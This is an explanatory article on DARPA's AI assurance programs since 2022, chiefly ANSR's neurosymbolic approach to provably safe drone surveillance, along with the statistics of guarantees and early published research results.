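# DARPA's AI assurance programs since 2022: ANSR, AI Forward and AI Quantified

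## What is DARPA, and what does it mean to assure an AI system?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), pays companies, universities and laboratories to attempt high-risk advances in military technology. Since 2022 DARPA has run three efforts to address the same problem. The armed forces want to use AI systems where an error can kill people or wreck a mission, but engineers have no reliable way to show beforehand how such systems will behave. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) builds systems that combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit rules and logical reasoning. AI Forward gathered researchers to propose new directions for trustworthy AI. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) looks for mathematics that would let evaluators guarantee what generative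 models, which produce text or images, can and cannot do.

### How a DARPA program runs

The US government created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, DARPA had more than 200 government employees, about 100 of them program managers, and a budget of $3.5 billion that year. It runs no laboratories of its own. In fiscal 2020, companies did 62% of its research by value and universities 18%. DARPA money contributed to the internet, GPS and stealth technology. It also paid for research on telepathy and for a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam. The agency accepts such failures as a result of pursuing ambitious projects, so its launch of a program on AI guarantees is weak evidence that such guarantees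 are achievable.

Each program starts with a program manager, typically a scientist, engineer or entrepreneur from outside government, who joins DARPA for a limited term. The manager conceives the program, sets its milestones and in effect chooses the teams, and need not consult outside reviewers. The heads of the technical office and the agency must agree to start or stop the work. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* gives the term as two years, with a possible extension to four. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service put the usual stay at three to five years. *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), a former manager's account for the Computing Research Association, gave six years as the maximum and mentioned that every manager's badge carries an expiry date. The deadline creates urgency, but some critics hold that rapid turnover erodes the agency's memory and leads it to repeat work. ANSR's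 planned 48 months would fill the longest term DARPA now offers, not counting the time its manager spent designing the program.

Once the directors agree, DARPA publishes a solicitation, a public document that states a program's goals, structure and measures of success and invites proposals. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a typical example, came out on 1 June 2022, asked for short abstracts by 13 June and full proposals by 26 July, and told bidders to budget for a start on 5 January 2023. For AIQ proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) gives the most weight to scientific merit, then to relevance to the agency's mission, then to a realistic cost. Reviewers judge each proposal individually instead of ranking them against each other, and DARPA then funds as many acceptable ones as the budget allows.

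DARPA calls the winning teams "performers" and divides the work among them by technical area, numbered TA1, TA2 and so on. ANSR has four areas: algorithms, methods of assurance, a platform with a mission to run on it, and adversarial testing. The agency planned several awards for algorithms, so that competing designs would face the same tasks, but only one for adversarial testing. Every award contains a clause meant to make performers, including competitors, exchange information openly.

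ANSR has three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months, and AIQ has two of 18 months each. Every phase ends with demonstrations or evaluations, and the solicitation sets numerical targets in advance. One ANSR target is that a system should lose less than 5% of its performance when testers change the types and movements of objects in a scene. DARPA writes that such figures "may serve" as a basis for deciding on continued funding, so the program manager can stop a project that misses a target but doesn't have to.

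A separate team does the testing. In ANSR, according to SpaceWar, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory evaluates what the other teams build, and the solicitation makes the testers a red team, which attacks a claim to find out whether it holds. AIQ bars any organisation from working on both the mathematics and its evaluation. According to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, the software company leads test and evaluation, and a government team works alongside it. This keeps builders from evaluating their own work, but the testers are not independent of DARPA, which pays both sides. In ANSR, the testers also help refine the program's measures of success.

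### Assurance and benchmarks

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what it should and not do what it should not. It requires a specification that states precisely what the system should do, such as keeping ten metres from any building or never reporting a civilian car as a military vehicle. In the ANSR solicitation, to assure an algorithm means to "formally establish that its function and behavior satisfies the specifications". DARPA expects that nobody will be able to analyse in advance everything a learning system might do, so it asks performers to map "assured regions" of behaviour, where they can find a proof, and "regions of no-assurance", where they must estimate the risk.

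Engineers often organise their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An earlier DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, produced a framework for making such arguments about machines with learned components. The main claim is that the developers have found the major safety hazards and dealt adequately with their root causes. Narrower claims support it, and each rests on evidence such as a proof, a simulation or a test result. A sceptic can then find and challenge the weakest step.

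A benchmark is much simpler. It is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a system correctly identifies 95 of 100 photographed vehicles. That score describes only its performance on those 100 photographs. To be confident about the next photograph, we also need an argument that it resembles the ones in the test. On the AI Quantified program's web page, *AIQ*, DARPA compares current evaluation to giving AI systems the quizzes one would give a person, and says there is no reason to expect the same answers after even a simple rewording of the question.

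The scoring rule can mislead as well. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit number right half the time, independently of the others, will get the whole number right in about 3% of attempts (0.5 to the fifth power). If its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, it will get the whole number right in 59% of attempts. An all-or-nothing score would show a sudden leap in arithmetic even if the underlying skill had grown steadily. DARPA cites research attributing abilities that had seemed to appear unpredictably as models grew to unsuitable scoring, and counts this among the harms of assessment methods it calls "ad hoc". A benchmark score can still serve as evidence in an assurance case, but the case must also include reasons to expect the score to hold in situations nobody tested, which is the problem of generalization.

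The ANSR solicitation informally defines trust as confidence that an autonomous system can perform an *underspecified* task. This creates a difficulty because assurance in the strict sense begins from a specification, and the less precisely people can specify what a system should do, the less they can prove about it.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee is a statement about a system's behaviour that follows from stated assumptions, either with certainty or with a stated probability. The three kinds that matter for DARPA's programs are proofs over a stated set, probabilistic bounds and checked predictions.

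A proof over a stated set covers every case in that set. For example, the controller of the traffic lights at a crossroads has a limited number of states, and a limited number of events, such as a timer running out or a pedestrian pressing a button, can move it from one state to another. A computer can search every reachable state and confirm that none shows green in both directions. Because the search checks all of them rather than a sample, no probability of error remains within the model. The proof does not cover faults outside the model, such as a crossed wire in one of the lamps. For a neural network that recognises vehicles, the stated set might be all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. A proof for that set would not cover a photograph of the same vehicle in fog.

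A probabilistic bound limits how often something goes wrong, and holds with a stated probability. For example, a factory cannot test every fuse to its limit, because the test destroys the fuse. Suppose it tests 300 fuses drawn at random from a large batch, and every one works. If 1% of the batch were faulty, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower still if more were faulty. The factory can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the batch are faulty. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure support a bound of about 3/*n* at that level of confidence, so showing that failures occur less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. The bound applies only to the batch from which the fuses were randomly drawn, not to a batch from another machine. Similarly, a bound for an AI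 system may not hold after a distribution shift, when people use the system in situations that differ from those in which they trained or tested it.

A checked prediction starts from a theory. Before a new bridge opens, for example, engineers may calculate how far the deck should sag under a given weight, then park loaded trucks on it and measure the sag. If the numbers agree, they have reason to trust the same calculation for loads they never try. *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), DARPA's announcement of AIQ, opens with transport engineering, including bridges. Part of AIQ follows the same pattern. A method is given some of a model's results and succeeds if it predicts others to within 5% of the measured values.

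This kind of agreement guarantees less than a proof does, because a theory can match every check and still fail just beyond them. How much it guarantees depends largely on how far the checks are from the data used to develop the theory. Bridge engineers can use well-tested laws of mechanics to predict how a bridge will behave under a new load, but nobody has laws that good for generative models, and AIQ was created partly to find them. If evaluators choose their checks at random, they can use the hits and misses to calculate a probabilistic bound on the method's errors, though this bound has the same weakness as the one for the fuses.

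### Where DARPA stood in 2022

ANSR followed AI Next, a broader campaign that DARPA (2018) announced on 7 September 2018 as an investment of more than $2 billion in new and existing programs. DARPA later reported in *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* that it had invested more than that amount since 2018. The campaign also used AI Exploration projects, small contracts that start within three months of an announcement and test within 18 months whether an idea is feasible.

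DARPA based AI Next on what it saw as the limits of two earlier kinds of AI. Early systems followed rules that experts wrote by hand. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* cites tax software as a success of this approach and the cost of writing the rules as its limit. Machine learning systems learned patterns from large amounts of data instead, but their failure modes were poorly understood, and they could easily be fooled by changes to an input that would never fool a person. DARPA wanted a "third wave" of systems that would recognise new situations and adapt to them.

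When DARPA (2022) announced ANSR in June 2022, it said that systems that learn from data lack transparency and robustness, while systems built on explicit knowledge and logic can be assured but cannot cope with the uncertainties of the real world. According to the solicitation, engineers can take a rule-based controller apart, analyse the pieces and verify them against a specification. But its rules do not cover unanticipated events, and common sense is hard to write down as rules. DARPA gives the example of Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that is still inadequate for many real-world tasks.

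For learned components, DARPA's Assured Autonomy program had shown the limits of building safeguards around a neural network. Its tools could monitor the network, detect unexpected inputs or behaviour, and switch to a fallback that kept the vehicle safe. With a brittle network, however, the fallback triggers so often that the vehicle stays safe but fails to complete its mission. Retraining was also the only way to repair a defect, and it might not remove it. DARPA concluded that the learning algorithm itself had to change, and is trying to change it with ANSR's hybrid systems.

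Part of this diagnosis soon became outdated. In 2022 DARPA called the industry's move towards ever larger models unsustainable because of the computing power and data they need. Two years later, in the AIQ solicitation, it credited AI with near-human performance in text generation, planning and game playing. Its view of assurance had hardly changed, though. DARPA wrote in the same document that methods for guaranteeing the capabilities and limitations of AI systems "do not currently exist".

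### Timeline

The ANSR and AIQ solicitations came from DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which DARPA renamed the Information Processing Techniques Office in May 2026 (DARPA, 2026). CLARA comes from the Defense Sciences Office.

- **June 2022:** DARPA publishes the ANSR solicitation.
- **February 2023:** DARPA (2023) announces AI Forward and invites applications to two summer workshops.
- **June 2024:** DARPA publishes the AIQ solicitation.
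- **February 2026:** DARPA invites proposals on high-assurance AI for CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*.
- **June 2026:** With DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the agency and the National Science Foundation announce a joint program on national-security AI problems that industry neglects.

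## How is the ANSR program meant to make autonomous systems trustworthy?

ANSR's test case is a surveillance flight over a crowded city. At present, soldiers watch such an area in person or pilot a drone that sends back video. Either way, they must tell fighters from civilians, work out what people are doing, decide where to look next and keep any drone hidden and intact. In the mission described in DARPA's ANSR solicitation, a soldier would only choose the area. The drone would do everything else and gradually build a "common operating picture", an account of who and what is where and which routes are safe or dangerous.

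The drone would also carry an "effects payload", a military term for equipment that acts on a target, such as a weapon or a jammer. A human supervisor would control its use, but DARPA still regards a system that carries such a payload as safety-critical and wants strong guarantees that the system will avoid collisions and complete its mission.

### DARPA's definition of a trustworthy system

The solicitation defines a trustworthy system as one that is "robust to domain-informed and adversarial perturbations", is supported by "an assurance framework that creates and analyzes heterogenous evidence towards safety and risk ...", and is "predictable with respect to some specification and models of 'fitness'". DARPA's program web page, *ANSR*, gives the same definition.

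A perturbation is a change in what the system encounters. Domain-informed perturbations are changes that could plausibly happen in the setting, such as a street full of motorcycles where the training scenes had cars. Adversarial perturbations are made by an opponent, who might paint a pattern on a vehicle to make the network misread it. Robustness against opponents is harder to achieve. DARPA cites theoretical work that found some vulnerability of this kind to be fundamental to current machine learning. In practice, the robustness condition can therefore only limit the damage, which fits DARPA's target of losing less than 5% of performance under adversarial testing.

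The heterogeneous evidence in an assurance case is a mixture of proofs, simulations and tests. DARPA needs the mixture because no single method covers a whole drone. A proof can show whether a flight plan avoids the buildings on a map, but nobody can prove that a camera will recognise a building in the rain, so evidence about the camera has to come from tests.

Predictability means that the system behaves as specified. DARPA's term "fitness", which it puts in quotation marks, most likely refers to how well the system does its job rather than whether it breaks a rule. For example, a drone sent to collect information would fail at its job if it hovered over its launch site all day, even though it broke no safety rule.

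The definition of trustworthiness does not mention accuracy, unless "fitness" covers it. A recogniser that was right 60% of the time in all conditions would be robust and predictable but of little use, so DARPA measures accuracy separately. To judge trustworthiness, DARPA asks testers to look for acceptable performance when events depart from the planned scenario, and for behaviour that the assurance argument makes transparent and predictable. DARPA concedes that trustworthiness is hard to quantify, and made measuring it a research task for the testing team.

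### Why DARPA wanted hybrid systems

DARPA says machine learning has several of its weaknesses because learning systems cannot use background knowledge and because they treat each set of data as unrelated to the others. A person watching a street, by contrast, uses background knowledge and connects one observation to the next. If a truck passes behind a building, the person expects it to come out on the other side.

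Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs fit the data as well as possible. The resulting network may fit well without representing anything about what produced the data, so DARPA expects it to fail outside the range of its training examples. The solicitation sketches an alternative procedure that first trains the network as usual, then searches for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the same data. The procedure scores the network and this symbolic description together, and repeats the cycle until the description stops changing.

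The finished system would also revise each answer until it agreed with both the network and the symbolic description. Suppose the network labels a shape on a rooftop as a truck. The label contradicts a rule that trucks stay on roads, so the system changes it to a water tank. Engineers can also compare the symbolic description with a specification, which they cannot easily do with millions of network parameters.

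DARPA called this sketch "notional" and let teams propose other designs, as long as they integrated learning and reasoning deeply. It still held that view when it presented CLARA, a later program, judging that "tacking on" specialised reasoning tools to machine learning is insufficient (DARPA, 2026).

In 2022 the evidence for the idea came mainly from two specific applications. Anderson and colleagues (2020) built a system that learned its control policies as small programs that people could read and verify. According to DARPA, it performed well in a familiar environment and did not crash in an unfamiliar one. Gothoskar and colleagues (2021) used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects were and which way they faced, and in several cases achieved accuracy 30–40% above the baseline. The two results covered control and perception separately, and neither tested a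 system that has to perceive, plan and fly at once, as the surveillance mission requires.

### The four technical areas and their teams

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions*, published on 25 September 2023, named the teams. By then, Alvaro Velasquez had replaced Sandeep Neema, who was managing the program when DARPA announced it in June 2022.

The work starts with the mission (TA3), which is the responsibility of the company Systems & Technology Research. Under the solicitation, the TA3 team provides a vehicle that can already navigate by its sensors, and a simulated copy with realistic flight dynamics so that other teams can experiment before the real vehicle flies. It also breaks the mission into smaller challenge problems for the algorithm teams and supplies the data and background knowledge they need. That knowledge may include maps, rules of engagement and facts about how different vehicles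 move.

Eight organisations build the hybrid algorithms (TA1): the University of California, Los Angeles; the University of Central Florida; SRI International; Monash University; Carnegie Mellon University; Vanderbilt University; the University of California, Berkeley; and Collins Aerospace. DARPA asked for algorithms for perception, planning and control, and for architectures that combine many of them. The hard problems it listed included extracting symbols from a network's internal representation and using context to guide how the network adapts. It also wanted the symbols in a form that assurance tools can process, such as logical formulas, state machines or differential equations.

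SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace also develop the assurance methods (TA2). They translate a trained hybrid system into a form that software can analyse, then look for the assured region, where they can prove that the system meets its specification. DARPA wants this region to cover as many as possible of the situations likely to arise in the mission. The teams can enlarge it by changing the system or relaxing the specification. For example, they might be able to prove that a drone will stay ten metres from every building only in light wind, but five metres in much stronger wind. Somebody then has to decide whether the shorter distance is acceptable for the mission. Outside the region, DARPA wants the teams to estimate the risk and reduce it.

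All four assurance teams also build algorithms, which DARPA invited by accepting joint proposals for these two areas only. A team can therefore design an algorithm with its proof in mind. But because the teams make claims about systems like their own, the work of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (TA4) is more important. The laboratory builds the test equipment and benchmarks, and tries to deceive the learned components.

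DARPA gave no total cost for the program in these announcements. *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), an analysis by the defence market research firm Forecast International, lists figures from the Pentagon's budget documents of $9.62 million for fiscal 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026, or about $47 million in total. The firm attributed the drop in 2026 to a move of the program within DARPA's budget and, probably, to its approaching end, so the total may not be the full cost.

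The Johns Hopkins laboratory's testing contract is worth up to $5.5 million, began in April 2023 and could run until March 2027, according to *HR001122D0001-HR001123F0015*, a record on the contract-tracking site HigherGov. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* puts the institute's funding at $5.4 million. SRI is using it to develop TrinityNS, a framework that combines logic programming with foundation models, which are large networks that developers can adapt to many tasks. DARPA had called the growth of this kind of large model unsustainable.

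### From games to live flights

The program moves from games to real flights in three phases. In the first phase, teams work on separate parts of the mission in multiplayer gaming environments and other simulations, and each experiment assumes the other parts are handled. One experiment tests whether the system chooses safe manoeuvres, assuming it perceives its surroundings perfectly. Another tests whether it understands a scene and recognises what people are doing, while a person guides the flying. In a third experiment, the system assembles the operating picture with perfect perception and a human guide.

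The second phase joins these parts into a complete mission, in which the drone's observations determine its route, which in turn determines what it sees next. Testers measure how complete, accurate and timely the operating picture is, how efficiently the drone scans the area, how much human effort it needs and how long it takes from detection to effect. They also check whether the assurance claims are correct. The third phase repeats the mission in live exercises at military facilities, with reviews after each exercise and comments from soldiers. If the other teams started when the Johns Hopkins contract did, the second phase began in October 2024 and the third in January 2026.

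Besides the 5% limit on lost performance, DARPA set a target of a tenfold improvement over current baselines. The comparison is with a remotely piloted drone that uses the best machine learning available. DARPA projected that such machine learning would recognise objects in images and video with 60% accuracy after a moderate amount of training, and it put the accuracy of activity recognition at 30–40% or less on a 2020 benchmark. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the target makes sense for these measures only as a tenfold cut in errors, which would require 96% accuracy for objects and 93–94% for activities.

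### From sensor data to a proof

A simple design shows how a hybrid system could provide a guarantee, though the solicitation does not prescribe a single design. Suppose a drone must cross a district to reach the area it will watch. Its specification requires it to stay at least ten metres from every building and to fly only along streets free of hostile forces.

A neural network first turns camera images into symbols, short statements that a logical program can use, such as "Mill Street is clear" or "there is a checkpoint on the bridge". A planner then uses these statements, a map, the two rules and a model of how the drone moves to choose a route of ten streets. Finally, a verification program checks that every position the drone could reach along the route, in winds up to a stated speed, is at least ten metres from any building on the map and above a street that the network has labelled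 clear.

The result is a proof over a stated set, like the one for the traffic lights. Engineers could hardly obtain such a proof for a single network that turned images directly into steering commands, because to state the second rule they would have to define, in pixels, every possible image of a street free of hostile forces. If the system converts images into symbols before choosing a steering command, they can state the rule in one line.

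However, the drone is guaranteed to obey both rules only if the labels are right, the map is accurate, the drone moves as the model predicts and the wind stays below the limit. The proof covers the plan but not the step from images to labels.

### How perception errors limit the guarantee

If the network labels each street correctly 99% of the time, and a mistake about one street does not change the chance of a mistake about another, the chance that all ten labels are right is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%. The drone can therefore count on obeying the second rule on only about nine flights in ten. A better proof would not help, because the proof is already correct.

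Longer missions need much better perception:

| Accuracy of each observation | Chance that 10 are all right | Chance that 100 are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 96% | 66% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The 60% in the table is DARPA's baseline accuracy for recognising objects, and the 96% is the accuracy after a tenfold cut in errors. A system that met this target would get ten observations in a row right about two-thirds of the time. If testers changed the scene and its accuracy fell by a twentieth, the largest drop DARPA would accept, it would get ten in a row right only 40% of the time.

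These figures assume that labeling mistakes are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that all ten labels on a flight are right still lies between 90% and 99%. It cannot fall below 90%, because ten risks of 1% add up to at most 10%. It is higher when mistakes bunch together, as when fog spoils several labels at once, and reaches 99% if the ten labels are always all right or all wrong. But the 99% accuracy for each label may not hold against an opponent, who needs to deceive the network about only one street and can pick the street where that is easiest.

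Evidence for the 99% has to come from tests. By the rule of thumb for the fuses, it takes about 300 error-free observations to show 99% accuracy with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 to show 99.99%. The test conditions also have to resemble those in which the drone will fly.

Repeated observations can make up for a weak network. If the drone looks at each street three times and takes the majority label, the chance of a wrong label falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and all ten labels are right 99.7% of the time. This works only if the errors are independent, and three images from the same camera in the same fog will often contain the same mistake. DARPA's case for reasoning is most plausible here, because a map or a rule about how trucks move can expose an error that another photograph would repeat. How much this helps depends on how many errors the map or rules contradict.

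The first-phase experiment on manoeuvres assumes perfect perception, so a success there would show that the planning and the proof work, but not how often the labels are right. A wrong label can reach the planner and affect where the drone flies only in the second phase.

### The comparison with Assured Autonomy

DARPA's earlier program, Assured Autonomy, handled the same errors from outside the learned component, with monitors and fallbacks.

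If a perfect monitor of this kind noticed every wrong label and sent the drone home, no flight would break the second rule. But with ten observations at 99% accuracy, about one flight in ten would turn back, and with a hundred observations, nearly two in three would. A real monitor would also raise false alarms and turn back more flights. These frequent returns explain why DARPA found fallbacks inadequate.

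ANSR still includes monitoring, since DARPA asked algorithm teams to explain how they would monitor and regulate each component of a larger system. The program also tries to make errors rarer and easier to repair. An engineer who finds a faulty rule in a symbolic policy can correct it and run the proof again, which is more direct than retraining a network. This advantage applies only to the symbolic part. If the network mistakes a water tank for a truck and no rule contradicts the error, the engineer still has to retrain the network.

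## What have ANSR's hybrid systems shown so far?

Most of the public evidence about ANSR comes from academic papers that acknowledge its funding. Four of them, published between June and November 2024, apply symbolic methods to a language model, a driving robot, a learning agent in a simple simulated world, and a simulated drone on search missions. They appeared around the planned end of the program's first phase, so they are early results on parts of the problem. All but the drone paper also had other sponsors.

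### A language model that has to follow a rule

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one of them. A user can ask for a sentence that ends with "in the park", but this procedure doesn't guarantee that ending.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes Ctrl-G, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, that adjusts these probabilities so that the finished text must satisfy a rule. The user writes the rule as a finite automaton, which works like a flow chart that reads the text token by token. The chart for requiring the phrase "gets cold" has three states. It moves from the first to the second when it reads "gets", and on to the third if "cold" comes next. Most other words send it back to the first.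 Once it reaches the third state it stays there, and any text that ends there satisfies the rule.

For each candidate token, Ctrl-G multiplies two probabilities:

P(next token | text so far, rule) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(rule satisfied | text so far, next token)

The language model supplies the first. The second is hard to calculate because it requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text. Ctrl-G therefore estimates it with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text trained on five million samples from the language model. In the simpler model, each token depends only on a hidden state, so Ctrl-G can calculate the probability exactly by working backwards from the end of the text.

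Suppose the text must end with "in the park", and the language model gives "suspected" a probability of 0.3 and "walking" 0.2. The simple model puts the chance of ending with the phrase at 0.001 after "suspected" and 0.05 after "walking". Ctrl-G multiplies each pair of probabilities, getting 0.0003 and 0.01, so it is about 33 times as likely to choose "walking". A cruder filter that only blocked tokens that make the rule impossible to satisfy would allow both words, and might have to force the phrase onto the end of an unrelated sentence.

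Ctrl-G's output always follows the rule, provided that some text within the length limit can satisfy it. If a token would make the rule impossible to satisfy, its second probability is zero and Ctrl-G cannot choose it. If the hidden Markov model imitates the language model badly, the text would read worse but still follow the rule.

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on 800 story passages. The models had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, usually while including given phrases, keeping to a set length, or both. The researchers applied Ctrl-G to TULU2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and compared it with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received these rules in their prompts. Paid annotators, who did not know the rules, rated the texts from 1 to 5.

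| System | Rules followed, continuing | Rules followed, filling a gap | Quality, continuing | Quality, filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2-7B alone | 23% | 12% | 3.83 | 2.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 29% | 4.38 | 2.27 |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 36% | 4.40 | 3.44 |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 100% | 4.08 | 3.67 |

GPT-4 was better at continuing stories, but Ctrl-G was slightly better at filling gaps. Zhang and colleagues also found that 92% of Ctrl-G's continuations and 79% of its gap fillings both followed the rules and scored above 3, compared with 56% and 24% for GPT-4.

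Ctrl-G guarantees only that the output follows the rule, not that it is correct. In another experiment, the team used Ctrl-G to make TULU2-7B mention all the numbers in the question on 293 school mathematics problems where it had left some out. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points, but only to 28.3%. Similarly, an automaton could require every military report to contain a grid reference, but it could not check whether the reference was correct.

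### A driving robot that checks its plans

In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Bhatt, Yang and colleagues address errors of perception as well as planning. The team, at the University of Texas at Austin, received its ANSR funding through RTX, the parent company of Collins Aerospace. It used LLaVA, an open model that takes in images and text, to write driving plans. The system separately estimates how likely LLaVA is to have recognised the objects in a scene and how likely the resulting plan is to obey the traffic rules.

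For the first estimate, the team used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a network's confidence scores into error rates. Suppose engineers have 99 labelled photographs. They record the network's confidence in the correct label for each photograph, then find the highest value that at least 95 of the 99 scores reach. For the next photograph, they list every label whose confidence reaches that value. The list has at least a 95% chance of containing the correct label, however bad the network is, although a bad network will produce long lists. As with the fuses, the new photograph must come from the same source as the first 99.

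A robot needs a single label rather than a list. For each new image, Bhatt and colleagues find the error rate at which the list would shrink to one label and calculate a score from that rate. If the score falls below 0.7, the robot looks at the scene again from another angle or after a short delay. The standard theorem requires engineers to fix the error rate before they see the image, so it is safer to treat the score as an estimate than as a guaranteed bound.

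To check the plans, the team wrote ten traffic rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen always, next or eventually. One rule is that the robot must always wait for a pedestrian. A program translates the written plan into a sequence of states, and a model checker, which can search all of those states, tests the sequence against the rules. The check relies on the model's description of the scene, so a plan could pass even if the model overlooked a pedestrian.

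Model checking becomes exponentially slower as the rules involve more basic statements, so the team checked plans for 400 simulated scenes in advance. While driving, the system prompts the language model to judge whether its plan follows the rules, and uses the earlier results to convert the model's confidence into a probability. The robot therefore relies on a statistical estimate during a drive, not a proof.

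The checker also helped train the model. Bhatt and colleagues had LLaVA write plans for simulated scenes, discarded images whose contents the model was uncertain about, and retrained it on the plans that passed. On 50 real driving scenes, the average probability that a plan would satisfy the rules rose from 31.6% to 95.9%. An earlier method that also trained on checked plans but kept the uncertain images reached 93.3%, so most of the improvement came from training on checked plans.

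In one test scene, the light was red and people were crossing, but the instruction was to turn right at a nonexistent stop sign. The original model planned to turn right, and the version trained by the earlier method planned to drive forward because there was no stop sign. The new version planned to wait for the green light and then turn.

Four of its 50 plans still broke a rule. All four scored below 0.7 for obeying the rules, so refusing to carry out plans with such scores would have cut violations from 8% to zero. That would have left at most 46 plans, and by the rule of thumb for the fuses, 46 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6.5%. The calibration images came from a simulator, so any bound for real roads also requires evidence that the simulator and real roads are alike. Bhatt and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and some data to support that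 similarity.

### An agent that receives its task as a flow chart

Ctrl-G uses automata to restrict what a model writes. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) uses them to give tasks to an agent that learns by trial and error from rewards. A task described in ordinary language may be ambiguous, but a flow chart for "visit A, then B, and never touch C" has only one meaning. A user can build a complicated task by requiring the agent to satisfy several charts at once.

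One neural network compresses the charts into a list of 32 numbers. A second network combines these numbers with what the agent observes to choose the agent's next move. After each move, the system updates the charts so that they describe only the rest of the task. Because the agent takes the whole task into account, it can avoid a common mistake of methods that plan one step at a time. For example, if it has to visit an orange square and then a green one, it can choose the orange square nearer to the green one, even when another orange square is closer to the agent.

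The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, first trained the compressing network separately on random tasks that involved reaching some things while avoiding others. It then trained agents in a seven-by-seven grid, where 12 letters each appeared twice, and in a continuous world, where the agent steered between coloured circles. In the grid, agents with the pretrained network completed more than 95% of the sampled tasks, while agents without the pretraining barely learned. Those with the pretrained network also handled longer tasks than they had practised, completing more than 90% of tasks that required reaching up to ten letters in order. On a separate set of tasks, they did about as well as agents using an earlier method that expresses tasks as logical formulas, even though the earlier method's agents had trained on tasks of that type.

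These are measured success rates, with no bound on how often an agent will fail. The guarantee covers the specification, because the chart defines exactly what counts as success. The agents also received correct labels for the squares, whereas a drone's labels would contain perception errors.

*Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further in theory by showing that this kind of learning problem is "PAC-learnable". With enough training, an agent will probably learn to act almost as well as possible. But if even the best possible agent would often fail in an environment, this result would not make the trained agent safe there.

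### Drone missions and the live exercise

*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes HAMERITT, a simulator that Systems & Technology Research and Microsoft built for the drone mission. Developed from Microsoft's open-source AirSim, it simulates a small drone searching a city for particular people and vehicles. Testers can add snow, fog, foliage or wind and change the time of day. The simulator connects to the evaluation team's equipment, so teams can train and be tested in the same environment.

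*NEUSIS* (2024) describes a hybrid system for such searches. The drone receives a short description, such as a red SUV or a pedestrian with a blue umbrella, and must find the target within a time limit while staying out of forbidden zones. One component identifies objects and locates them in three dimensions, another keeps a probabilistic map of what the drone knows, and a third chooses where to search and how to get there. This task is much closer to the surveillance mission than a grid of letters is, because recognition errors can make the drone search in the wrong place. The test used an AirSim benchmark from the program, so it provides evidence only about simulated cities.

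ANSR also supported work on proofs about neural networks alone. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists ANSR among the sponsors and reports on a contest between programs that try to prove properties of networks. Such proofs could become part of the evidence for a hybrid system.

Much less is public about the program as a whole. If it has kept to its original schedule, it entered its third phase in January 2026. It is unclear whether DARPA has held the planned live exercise, whether any team has met the target of a tenfold improvement, and whether the armed forces use any of the tools. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* describes the design of its TrinityNS framework but gives no results.

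### Hybrid systems and larger models

ANSR's program manager, Alvaro Velasquez, has argued publicly for hybrids as an alternative to making models ever larger. In *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) write that AI research relies too heavily on increasing data, computing power and model parameters. They accept that this approach has succeeded, but object that it has narrowed the range of methods researchers pursue, made it harder for anyone outside large technology companies to take part, and raised doubts about whether the growth in computing is sustainable. In an article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), where he works, Velasquez says that a newcomer now has to be a big technology company. The article cites an estimate that Google spent nearly $190 million to train Gemini.

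The authors have a stake in the question. One of them, Sandeep Neema, managed ANSR before Velasquez, and three others, including Bhatt, also wrote the driving study. Their case is largely about cost and access, so it could be right even if larger models were more capable than hybrids. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, make the more direct argument that large models still have trouble reasoning reliably with symbols.

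The main objection is that AI researchers have often built human knowledge into a system by hand, only for a more general method to overtake it once computers became faster. Computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

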